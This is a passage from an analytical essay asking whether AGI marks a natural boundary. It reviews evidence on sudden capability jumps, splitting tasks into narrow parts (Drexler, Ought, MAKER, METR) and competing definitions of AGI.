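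A sudden change can still be predictable, as boiling is. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasting such changes in small models before they happened. The method requires a known early sign of the ability, which researchers don't have for most of the abilities that worry them. Developers also train each of their largest models only once, so they have few failed runs to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. One of its examples is a sharp improvement in adding large numbers, which came from users telling models to work step by step rather than from the models' growth.

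### Would AGI arrive with a jump?

The experiments on emergence test particular skills in recent models. The research group AI Impacts asked more broadly whether progress would jump near AGI. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced the project as an attempt to write down arguments that had mostly been made in conversation. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, it counts a 2007 advance in computer chess as a jump of a little over five years. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in technology, and AI Impacts had verified about five, including nuclear weapons.

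The group excludes measures that start from zero, because any increase from zero is infinite in relative terms. This exclusion matters for AI benchmarks, since test makers usually design new ones so that current models score close to zero.

One argument in the review is that a system can replace a human worker only when it is good enough at every skill the job requires. By the time its weakest skill is adequate, its others may be far better than a person's, so employers would suddenly gain a superhuman worker. The arithmetic resembles the calculation with 20 parts. If a job requires 20 skills and a system has a 90 percent chance of being adequate at each, independently of the others, it has only a 12 percent chance of being able to take over the job. At 99 percent per skill, that chance rises to 82 percent.

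AI Impacts replies that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of machine replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. A new technology can also help workers before it can replace them. A system that is adequate at 18 of the 20 skills can do most of the work if a person supplies the other two. In many office jobs, the threshold exists because the employer chooses to require one system to do everything. In other jobs, it comes partly from the task. As AI Impacts points out, a human driver can't make use of the fast reactions of a computer that can't drive safely.

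AI Impacts also doubts that crossing a valuable threshold usually makes a technology suddenly more worthwhile. If reaching the next island is worth a fortune, shipbuilders will spend up to that much on a boat that can reach it, so the cost will absorb much of the gain. The argument is theoretical, and the group is unsure how well history supports it.

The best-known argument for a jump in ability comes from evolution. Humans diverged from other hominids recently in evolutionary terms, but only humans build cities and develop theories of physics. A small change in the brain seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. AI Impacts answers that evolution was selecting for survival and social success, where the human advantage over earlier hominids is much less obvious. If it had selected for science and engineering, it might have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were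 somewhat worse than humans at both. Like Ruthenis's critic, AI Impacts also suggests that language may explain much of the human lead.

A second version of the argument is about brain size. If a moderately larger brain made the difference between apes and physicists, a moderately larger computer might make a similar difference for AI. AI Impacts objects that hardware is easy to add, so developers would already be using a lot of it before they reached any given level of ability. A jump would happen only if the benefits of extra hardware began suddenly.

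Others expect a jump because general intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. This idea is close to the view that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. If nobody has found the algorithm yet, finding it could cause a jump. But if deep learning already is that algorithm, developers mainly need more hardware and adjustments, and progress might well be continuous. AI Impacts notes that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps. It found all these arguments weak but regarded the question as open.

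Progress since 2018 mostly favors the group's replies. Developers have in effect tested the argument from brain size by building ever larger models. According to Wei and colleagues, the relation between scale and prediction error had stayed smooth over more than seven orders of magnitude by 2022. Evolution didn't train apes for human tasks, but developers do train models for them, and this has produced systems at many levels between useless and expert. The transformer came closest to being the one algorithm, but it led to years of rapid improvement rather than immediate general capability. None of this rules out a better algorithm that nobody has found.

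*BRIDGE* (2026) measures the pace more directly, by estimating how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. For leading models released in 2025, this was between 1 and 2.5 hours, and it had been doubling about every six months. At that pace, a jump from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year would be about ten doublings, or five years of progress. That is half the size of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts considers rare, although its effect on the economy could be immense. A lack of ten-year jumps is therefore less reassuring when ordinary progress is this fast.

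### Capability has no natural unit

Judging the size of a jump in capability requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal gains. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI has no such scale. Ten degrees Celsius is the same increase anywhere on a thermometer, but ten more points on a mathematics test may represent a small improvement at the bottom of the range and a huge one at the top.

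FrontierMath shows how much depends on the scale. OpenAI's scores on Tier 4 rose from 38 to 83 and then to 97.6 percent. In percentage points, the first gain is three times as large as the second. But if you measure the odds of success, meaning the ratio of solved problems to unsolved ones, the gains are equal, because each multiplied the odds by about eight. (This ignores the corrections that Epoch AI made to the problems between the first two results.)

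Lewis gives a more extreme example from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks models can complete half the time. That length was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If every minute represented the same gain in capability, this one update would have exceeded all previous AI progress. Measured in doublings, the advance was about 1.3, only a little above the trend.

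The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a nearly straight line over the same years in which METR's task lengths rise exponentially. Lewis considers these essentially the same trend on different scales. The index's spacing comes from the S-shaped curve Epoch assumes, and Lewis notes that a different curve fits the benchmark scores about equally well. Measuring jumps in years, as AI Impacts does, reduces this dependence on scale but doesn't remove it. The method still requires extending the earlier trend, and a straight line through task lengths in minutes gives a very different forecast from a straight line through their doublings.

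Both measures show faster progress from 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length, but this apparent change of pace may come from the tests. Lewis suggests that newer reasoning tests may separate similar models more sharply than older tests did, which would make the same progress look faster, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. AI can also become more useful without test scores rising faster. Lewis thinks AI agents had transformed at least some software engineering while scores on coding tests stayed on trend.

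*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking important milestones separately instead of combining them into one number. This avoids comparing the sizes of unlike gains, but people still have to decide what counts as reaching each milestone.

Some findings don't depend on the choice of scale. Stretching or compressing a scale can't change which of two models scored higher or make a flat part of a curve slope, so Du and colleagues' models still show no progress on exam questions until their loss falls to about 2.2. Schaeffer and colleagues removed jumps by using details of the answers that the original scores left out, rather than by rescaling those scores. Inserting attention patterns into an earlier copy of a model restores the missing skill on any scale. But whether one advance was twice as large as another, or whether progress is accelerating, can depend on the scale.

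Checking whether many different abilities rise above chance at the same point can test the threshold claim without measuring the size of any leap. In small models, the timing varies from skill to skill and from run to run, which counts against a single point for all abilities. Du and colleagues tracked larger models but only 12 tasks, so much harder tasks could still share a turning point.

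## Can tasks that seem to need general capability be split into simpler parts?

A task doesn't require general capability if narrow systems can do every part of it and a simple procedure can combine the results. A tax office can process millions of returns even if nobody there understands the whole tax code, because each clerk handles one kind of form and fixed rules determine where the form goes next. If narrow AI systems could divide up the work of translating a novel or running a research project in this way, those tasks wouldn't need a generally capable system.

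The procedure for combining the parts has to be simple, something like counting votes or putting pages in order. Otherwise every task would count as splittable, because every computation can be broken into trivial parts. A language model's computation consists of an enormous number of multiplications and additions, but that doesn't make conversation a narrow task, since all the skill lies in how those operations are connected.

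### General intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the fullest case that narrow systems could jointly do whatever people expect of an AGI. His proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, describes a large collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translating or designing a part. Some services build new ones, so the collection can keep growing until it covers every task people want done.

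The main evidence comes from human organizations, which achieve things no individual could. Specialists in organic chemistry and in customer relations can train separately because neither field depends much on the other. Drexler adds that coordinating such specialists takes knowledge that overlaps only slightly with their own. Some AI systems also divide their work without instructions. One translation network from 2017 contained thousands of small subnetworks and a component that chose a few of them for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the subnetworks came to specialize in different features of language.

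Drexler also suggests a way to match tasks to services. A network would convert descriptions of tasks and services into lists of numbers and treat each list as a position in space, so that similar tasks lie close together. Each request would go to the nearest service. If none was near enough, the request would go to a slower service that trains a new service. If that failed, it would go to a system that does AI research.

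Relying on AI research as a last resort limits what the proposal can show about whether general capability is necessary, because AI research is itself a good candidate for an AGI-complete task. Drexler expects the research system to consist of narrower services as well, and accepts that the whole collection would amount to general artificial intelligence, though not a single agent. The comparison with organizations has a similar weakness, because their members are all generally capable people, and even a clerk who processes one kind of form can notice that a taxpayer has filled it in as a joke.

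The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that complex tasks divide so neatly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo described having to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing about them, and revising it along the way. It is hard to see how a service that understands ideas would pass such an impression to a service that writes essays. Ngo accepted that an AGI might have separate modules, but doubted that people could specify their roles well. By 2019, networks trained on a whole task were already outperforming systems assembled from hand-designed parts.

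Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it would be efficient to build those faculties once. Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that AI has since developed this way. Companies now train a foundation model on broad data and adapt it cheaply to particular jobs. In Barnett's hypothetical example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general system costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. Automating a thousand tasks would therefore cost $1,000 trillion separately, or about $2 trillion with the general system.

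This is a strong argument about what companies will build, but the necessity claim is about what is possible. Barnett also expects companies to compress their adapted models, because smaller models cost less to run. If a compressed translation model lost its other abilities but still translated novels well, it would be a counterexample to the necessity claim, even though it was made from a general model.

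### Working on a piece without seeing the whole

Ought, a research organization, studied factored cognition by testing whether a group of people can solve a complex problem when each member sees only a small piece of it. It ran these experiments before language models were good enough to take the people's place. The participants had general capability, so the experiments couldn't show what narrow systems can do, but they did show what is lost when nobody sees the whole problem.

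Ought (2018) built an app called Relay to find out how people would choose to divide their work. In that year's experiment, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems that would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone new. They started 40 problems and solved four. One problem went through 41 people, and a one-line bug remained at the end, probably because ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand the code and find the bug.

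The low score is partly due to a shortage of players, since 15 of the problems reached five people or fewer. One participant recalled making the most progress when the previous player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The players who worked out what should happen next therefore made good progress possible.

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) divided the work of judging arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each person saw one step of an argument but not the review or the other steps. Participants did no better than chance when they had no supporting steps to examine, but could tell some true claims from false ones when they had one or two levels of supporting steps. They disagreed so much, however, that the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their judgments, so there was no reliable way to combine them even for arguments of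 one to five steps.

### A million steps without a mistake

Splitting had a much more impressive success in November 2025, when Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but almost always failed with more.

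The new system, MAKER, gave every move to a fresh copy of a model. Each copy received only the information it needed for that move, then returned the move and the resulting position. More copies tried the same move until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes. MAKER also discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly. The system finished the puzzle without an error, and relatively small models were enough.

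Voting works because it makes rare errors much rarer. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. If it instead tries each step three times, independently, and takes the majority answer, a step fails only when at least two tries are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, so all 100 steps succeed 97 percent of the time.

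A majority of three would still leave about 310 errors in a million steps, so MAKER requires the winning answer to lead by k votes. If a model is right with probability p and its wrong answers all agree, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle with p at 99 percent.

| Required lead (k) | Average tries per step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect solution |
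|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

The steps have to be small for this to work. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error about once in 10^4,577 attempts. If the copies voted on whole solutions, the vote would fail because almost certainly none of them would have produced the correct one.

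Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model is right only 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers agree, a majority vote among three copies is right 35 percent of the time. If every copy misunderstands a step in the same way, extra votes don't help.

The Towers of Hanoi also had a known plan. With an even number of disks, a player can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right, going from the last peg back to the first, and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The player needs to know only the current position and which kind of move comes next. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether language models could carry out a long process reliably, so they took the definition of a step as given. They call the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question.

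Votes were also easy to count in the puzzle, because each step has one right answer and a program can check whether two answers match. A sentence can be translated well in many ways, so good translations would rarely match. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide when two answers are equivalent. For a joke in a novel, that model would have to recognize that two quite different versions are both funny, which is a large part of a translator's skill.

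The experiment does show that a model's failure on a long task is poor evidence that the task requires an ability the model lacks, because the model may be able to do every step but make too many mistakes along the way.

### Are long tasks just many short ones?

The pattern of AI agents' failures on ordinary work might indicate whether it has separable steps, even though none are listed. METR measured how often agents complete tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, that take people different lengths of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results fit well with a very simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task.

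Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If the half-life is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be about a third of its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so its 80 percent length should have been 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

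This constant failure rate would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks in which one failure ruins the whole task and recovery from mistakes is rare. An eight-hour task would then require the same abilities as eight one-hour tasks, but greater reliability. That would count against the idea that general capability is needed only once tasks become long. Ord presents the pattern as indirect evidence for this explanation and limits the claim to METR's tasks, all of which a computer could score. Anyone splitting a task would also need to know where one subtask ends and the next begins, which they couldn't learn from a constant failure rate.

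Later analyses have not supported a constant failure rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on these results, reports that the task lengths at which AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time are a quarter to a sixth of those at which they succeed 50 percent of the time, a wider gap than a constant rate predicts. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, other researchers found that the apparent failure rate declines as tasks get longer, and in 2026 Ord concluded that AI agents probably don't have a constant rate after all.

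People's results fit the model even less well. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of those that took 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 0.4 percent of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives about 6 percent because he halved the success rate each time the task length doubled, but the model requires squaring it. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, but a mixture of stronger and weaker workers could also produce this result.

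Mixed difficulty creates the same problem for AI agents. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task without failing and a 20 percent chance for a hard one, and half the tasks are of each kind. It completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 34 percent of two-hour tasks and 26 percent of three-hour tasks. A single 50 percent rate would give 50, 25 and 12.5 percent. The agent seems to become more reliable over time because it has already failed most of the hard tasks. Zhao proves that the declining curves researchers have fitted are compatible with a failure rate that stays constant, or even rises, within each task.

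Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. In all four experiments, which used two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared opening steps. The longer lists the models had to read seemed to be the largest cause. This result counts against modeling a long task as a chain of independent short ones, but it is encouraging for splitting tasks, because a system like MAKER gives each copy only the material for its own step and so avoids the longer lists.

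### Tasks that arrive whole

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research, which rarely comes with a plan. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results, and MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents' papers were rejected. A second model working with different software failed in similar ways.

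The engineering probably went better because it can be split into parts that an agent can test, for example by checking whether a program runs. An agent has no such test for deciding which experiment would answer the question. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have favored their own approaches. The study tested particular agents working on whole projects, so it can't show that a better-organized group of narrow systems would fail.

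Models do much better when someone else has specified what the finished work should do. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether they can rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. They get documentation, sample tests and a copy of the original program that they can run. The new program must match the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which are hidden from the model.

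Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which doesn't count as a solution under the benchmark's rules. On another task, a model worked for 19 days without human help.

The best overall score in early July 2026 was 56 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 achieved that score, but every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The benchmark's developers, quoted in Clark (2026), estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent. The original programs are public, so models may have seen their code in training. But memorization probably doesn't explain most of the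 results, since models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild others they had memorized.

A model working on a MirrorCode program has to devise the structure of the whole program without being told how to divide it into parts, so current models can plan a large project as well as carry out the steps. But they can run the original program whenever they are unsure how some part should behave, which is a great advantage over researchers, who have no finished copy of a discovery to consult.

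### Who does the splitting?

MirrorCode can't refute the necessity claim, because a general model both plans and writes the program. In the Towers of Hanoi, small models made the moves, but people had already decided what counted as a step. A defender of the necessity claim can therefore reply that choosing the parts takes general capability, so splitting a task only moves the difficulty into the planning.

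Ngo objected to Drexler's proposal for AI services, arguing that combining modules for new tasks would "require a broad understanding of the world". Ought's team likewise expected that deciding what to work on next would be critical to factored cognition. The objection resembles one made to the claim that a waterfall can play chess, which is that whoever writes the codebook for translating the water's motion into chess moves has to work out all the moves.

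Translating a novel might require preserving a lie in chapter two that should fool readers until chapter thirty. A fixed rule could send each sentence to a narrow translator and join the results, but the translator might make the lie obvious or lose it. An editor who had read the whole book could add a note asking the translator to keep the sentence ambiguous. The narrow translator might then succeed, but only because the editor had understood the plot.

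The objection goes too far if it counts every plan that people have ever made. People designed Deep Blue and invented long division, so chess and long division would both be AGI-complete if that work counted. Planning should count only if each instance of the task needs a new plan. One rule solves the Towers of Hanoi for any even number of disks, so the 20-disk version doesn't need a new plan. If a single scheme worked for translating every novel, the necessity claim would be false for literary translation, however clever the scheme's inventors were. Research seems to be different, because each new question calls for a new plan.

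Even a planner that is needed every time might be made of narrower parts. Ngo guessed that Drexler would say this about a system that coordinates other services, and thought the real disagreement was over how well such a coordinator could compete with a unified one. Splitting the planner's work, and then the work of planning that split, might eventually leave only simple steps, or it might reach a part that can't be divided. Nobody has shown which would happen in research.

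If the reply succeeds, it supports only the necessity claim. It gives no reason to think that a good planner could become a good therapist with little extra work, or that the ability to plan appears at a definite point. The rise in MirrorCode scores from an estimated 30 percent to 56 percent in a year looks more like gradual improvement, although there could have been a jump between the two scores.

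### A test that counts the planner's work

A fair test would fix the plan for splitting a task before anyone chose the material. For literary translation, researchers would write down how to split a novel, what information each part receives and how to join the results. They would record how many hours this took, then use narrow systems to carry out the plan unchanged on 20 novels chosen afterward. Publishers' editors would judge these translations alongside professional ones without knowing which were which. If the editors accepted about as many from the narrow systems as from the professionals, the claim that literary translation requires general capability would fail.

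The researchers would have to show that the workers were narrow. Giving a general language model only one sentence would not make it narrow, because it would still have all its training on subjects such as recipes and tax law. Each worker should therefore do badly on tasks outside its own, which might mean training small models for single jobs. The procedure that joins the workers' outputs should be limited to operations such as counting votes and ordering text, because a language model that smoothed the final draft could be doing much of the translating.

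The researchers could find out where general capability was needed by keeping the workers the same and changing the planner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that editors accept 3 of the 20 novels when a fixed rule splits up the work and 17 when a general model does. If a narrow program trained only to divide up novels also reaches 17, planning is another narrow skill. If it reaches 4, planning probably takes something this program lacks, though a better narrow planner might still exist.

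Researchers also need to check the planner's messages. A planner can ask a worker to keep a sentence ambiguous, but if it dictates the sentence, it has done the translation itself. Researchers could test for this by giving the same notes to much weaker workers. If the translations stayed just as good, the planner was doing most of the translating. They should also compare the total cost with that of one general model doing the whole job. A split that cost a thousand times as much would still refute the claim that the task requires general capability, but few publishers would use it.

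Researchers who try to split a task into simpler parts should report which parts they couldn't split and how much the result depended on them. Suppose narrow systems can translate 7,950 of a novel's 8,000 sentences, but the other 50 need someone who knows the whole book. If editors reject any version that gets those 50 wrong, the novel still needs a translator who has read it, even though narrow systems can handle more than 99 percent of the sentences.

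## Do definitions of AGI find a boundary or choose one?

Few people who define AGI now rely on a single task. Most list many abilities, pick some humans to compare systems with, and decide how well a system has to do. Comparing their definitions can provide evidence about whether general capability has a boundary of its own. Church and Turing defined computation in different ways, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is a good reason to think they had found a real boundary. If general capability has one too, people who define AGI carefully from different starting points should also draw the line in about the same place.

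### Ten abilities at ten percent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as a system that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of research on human test scores. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 percent, and a system becomes an AGI at 100 percent.

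GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep what it learned from one conversation to the next.

The list seems less arbitrary than most because it is based on so much research. But that research describes how people differ from one another, and language models needn't differ in the same ways. A structure based on the theory didn't fit the models that Ilić and Gignac studied.

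No such research supports the weights. Speed counts as much as mathematics, and one of the speed tests is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favor breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. By their figures, GPT-5 would score 90 percent if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning were counted, and 35 percent if only the other six abilities were counted.

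The method of combining the scores matters just as much. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, while other averages penalize weakness more heavily. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies a range of averages to the same ten abilities. GPT-5 scores 58 percent by the ordinary average, close to zero by the geometric mean, and 24 percent over the whole range of averages. Part of the argument for 24 percent is that GPT-5 scores 10 to 18 percent on a set of abstract puzzles, but percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance.

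The weights don't affect whether a system reaches 100 percent, because that requires full marks in every ability. The result depends instead on the human standard used to set full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every ability on the list, not just someone with a degree. A historian who has forgotten calculus would fall short. Anyone who lowered the cut-off to include the historian would have to choose a number, and the weights would then affect who passed.

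### Better than half of skilled adults

In *Position*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. A Competent AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. An Expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile and an Exceptional AGI the 99th. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, one level below Competent. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI".

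Morris and colleagues gave percentiles for their levels but left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high, though probably not 100 percent. Two people could therefore rate the same system differently without either making a mistake.

They also graded performance in steps but classed every system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way division and proposed five levels of generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a system at the fourth level as able to work in the majority of human cognitive domains. The five levels remove the single line between narrow and general, but "the majority" is another chosen cut-off.

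The choice of which humans to compare against is just as open. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers fill most jobs with specialists rather than randomly selected people, which favors a skilled comparison group. But when several of the Google DeepMind researchers returned to the subject in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), they proposed a broader group, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

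Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but not the same ten as Hendrycks and colleagues. They count social cognition as a separate ability, but not speed, because speed depends partly on hardware. They would also test a system together with its built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think a search tool can hide a poor memory.

Burnell and colleagues recommend a separate percentile for each ability, and one of their hypothetical systems beats the human median on all ten abilities. Few people would manage this, though it sounds average. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, roughly as in human tests, only one adult in eleven is above the median on all ten.

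### Work that someone pays for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves open whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the hours people work or the money they earn. Even so, it seems to involve fewer choices, since the list of tasks comes from the market and the tasks could be weighted by price. But Morris and colleagues say that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price.

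Prices also change once machines take over the work. Suppose a day's work in an economy costs $100, and a system outperforms people at $60 worth of it. That is most of the work by value, so the system counts as an AGI. Competition then cuts the price of the automated work by 90 percent, to $6, while the rest still costs $40. The system now outperforms people at only 13 percent of the work by value, so it no longer counts as an AGI, even though its abilities have not changed.

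OpenAI had to be more specific in its contract with Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies handled that condition. Under a 2023 agreement that journalists later uncovered, AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold therefore depended on what OpenAI had promised its investors. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone does.

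In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify it. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* made the company's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause. That September Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Lawyers can renegotiate a conceptual threshold, much as legislators changed the age of majority.

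### One system, several verdicts

The invented system below shows how much the weights and the human standard can matter. All scores are out of 100, and the system counts as an AGI if its average is at least as high as the comparison group's.

| | System | Typical adult | Skilled adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95 | 60 | 85 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 50 | 95 |
| Reasoning | 80 | 65 | 85 |
| Memory | 40 | 70 | 80 |
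| Average with equal weights | 76 | 61 | 86 |
| Average if memory counts for 60% | 59 | 65 | 83 |

With equal weights, the system is an AGI by the standard of typical adults but not by that of skilled adults. If memory gets 60 percent of the weight, it fails by both standards. *The Relativity of AGI* also makes the dependence of generality on the choice of tasks its main point. But if there were a sharp natural boundary, changing the weights would rarely change the result, because most systems would lie well to one side of it and would be classified the same way under most reasonable weights.

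Published definitions disagree in a similar way. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He or she checked it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels, psychological tests or efficiency at learning new skills, and the economic definition required evidence about replacing workers, which nobody had. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another judge might reach different verdicts. But the definitions measure different things and, unlike Church's and Turing's definitions of computability, they don't converge.

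Poorly drawn definitions could disagree even about a real boundary, so it is better to look at the data directly. Water boiling at sea level turns into steam about 1,600 times less dense, and no stable form of water there has a density in between. A natural boundary between narrow and general systems should leave a similar gap, with many systems on each side and few near the line.

No definition discussed here comes with evidence of such a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only two models. The 30 points between them reflect which models they chose, and their cut-off is 43 points above the better one. Morris and colleagues had no benchmark, and so no scores to examine. A gap is especially unlikely in human percentiles, because on a bell curve people are most crowded at the median. Moving a cut-off there by a tenth of a standard deviation puts 4 percent of people on the other side. In *AI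 labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes the AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel as calling the human level "an arbitrary point". According to AGI Society, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage would accept success at eight of ten varied tasks as strong evidence of generality. That cut-off is also a choice, since they could as easily have required seven.

This is only weak evidence against a natural boundary, because nobody has scored enough systems on the same broad tests to show whether there is a gap.

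### A real kind with vague edges

General capability could be real even if there is no gap between systems that have it and systems that don't. Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects how the world is organized, and not only how people choose to sort things. Gold is a standard example because every gold atom has 79 protons, an atom with 80 is mercury, and no element lies between them.

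The American philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many scientific categories are less tidy than this. He held that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some common cause keeps them together. Tigers have stripes, sharp claws and four legs, but a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. Shared ancestry and interbreeding explain why an animal with some of these properties usually has the rest. The edges of such a kind can be vague. While one species is splitting into two, there may be no right answer about how many there are, but this doesn't make tigers a human invention.

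The common cause distinguishes such a kind from a list of things that look alike. Carvers have long used the name jade for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which resemble each other but have different chemical compositions. A chemist who has studied only one of them can't assume the other will behave the same way.

For general capability, the cluster might include learning a task from a description, applying knowledge from one field in another, planning, and noticing one's own mistakes. A system with three of these would be a borderline case. The cluster would be a kind that supports the equivalence claim only if some mechanism inside the system produced these abilities together. Strengthening that mechanism should improve all of them, and damaging it should harm all of them.

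Correlated scores don't establish this, because the common cause could lie outside the system. In Burnham's contingent world, that cause is customers' demand for many abilities. The category "general-purpose model" would then help predict what companies sell, but not what a system could easily learn.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has suggested a possible internal cause. Musser reports that he argues language is an "AGI-complete" task, one that opens the way to broader abilities, because predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. People can lose language to brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, but Agüera y Arcas says language models don't separate language from other abilities so cleanly. If he is right, language could be AGI-complete for one type of system and not for another.

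Researchers could test this by disabling parts of a model and recording which abilities fail together. The evidence is mixed. Language models acquired many abilities by learning to predict text, but text covers almost every subject, so they may have learned many separate skills. When Liu, Guan and colleagues trained an agent in one environment, it got worse in the other three.

Even if Boyd's account fits general capability, it doesn't support the threshold claim. A cluster with vague edges has no definite point at which a system joins it, so people would still have to choose a cut-off in the vague region.

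### Milestones without AGI

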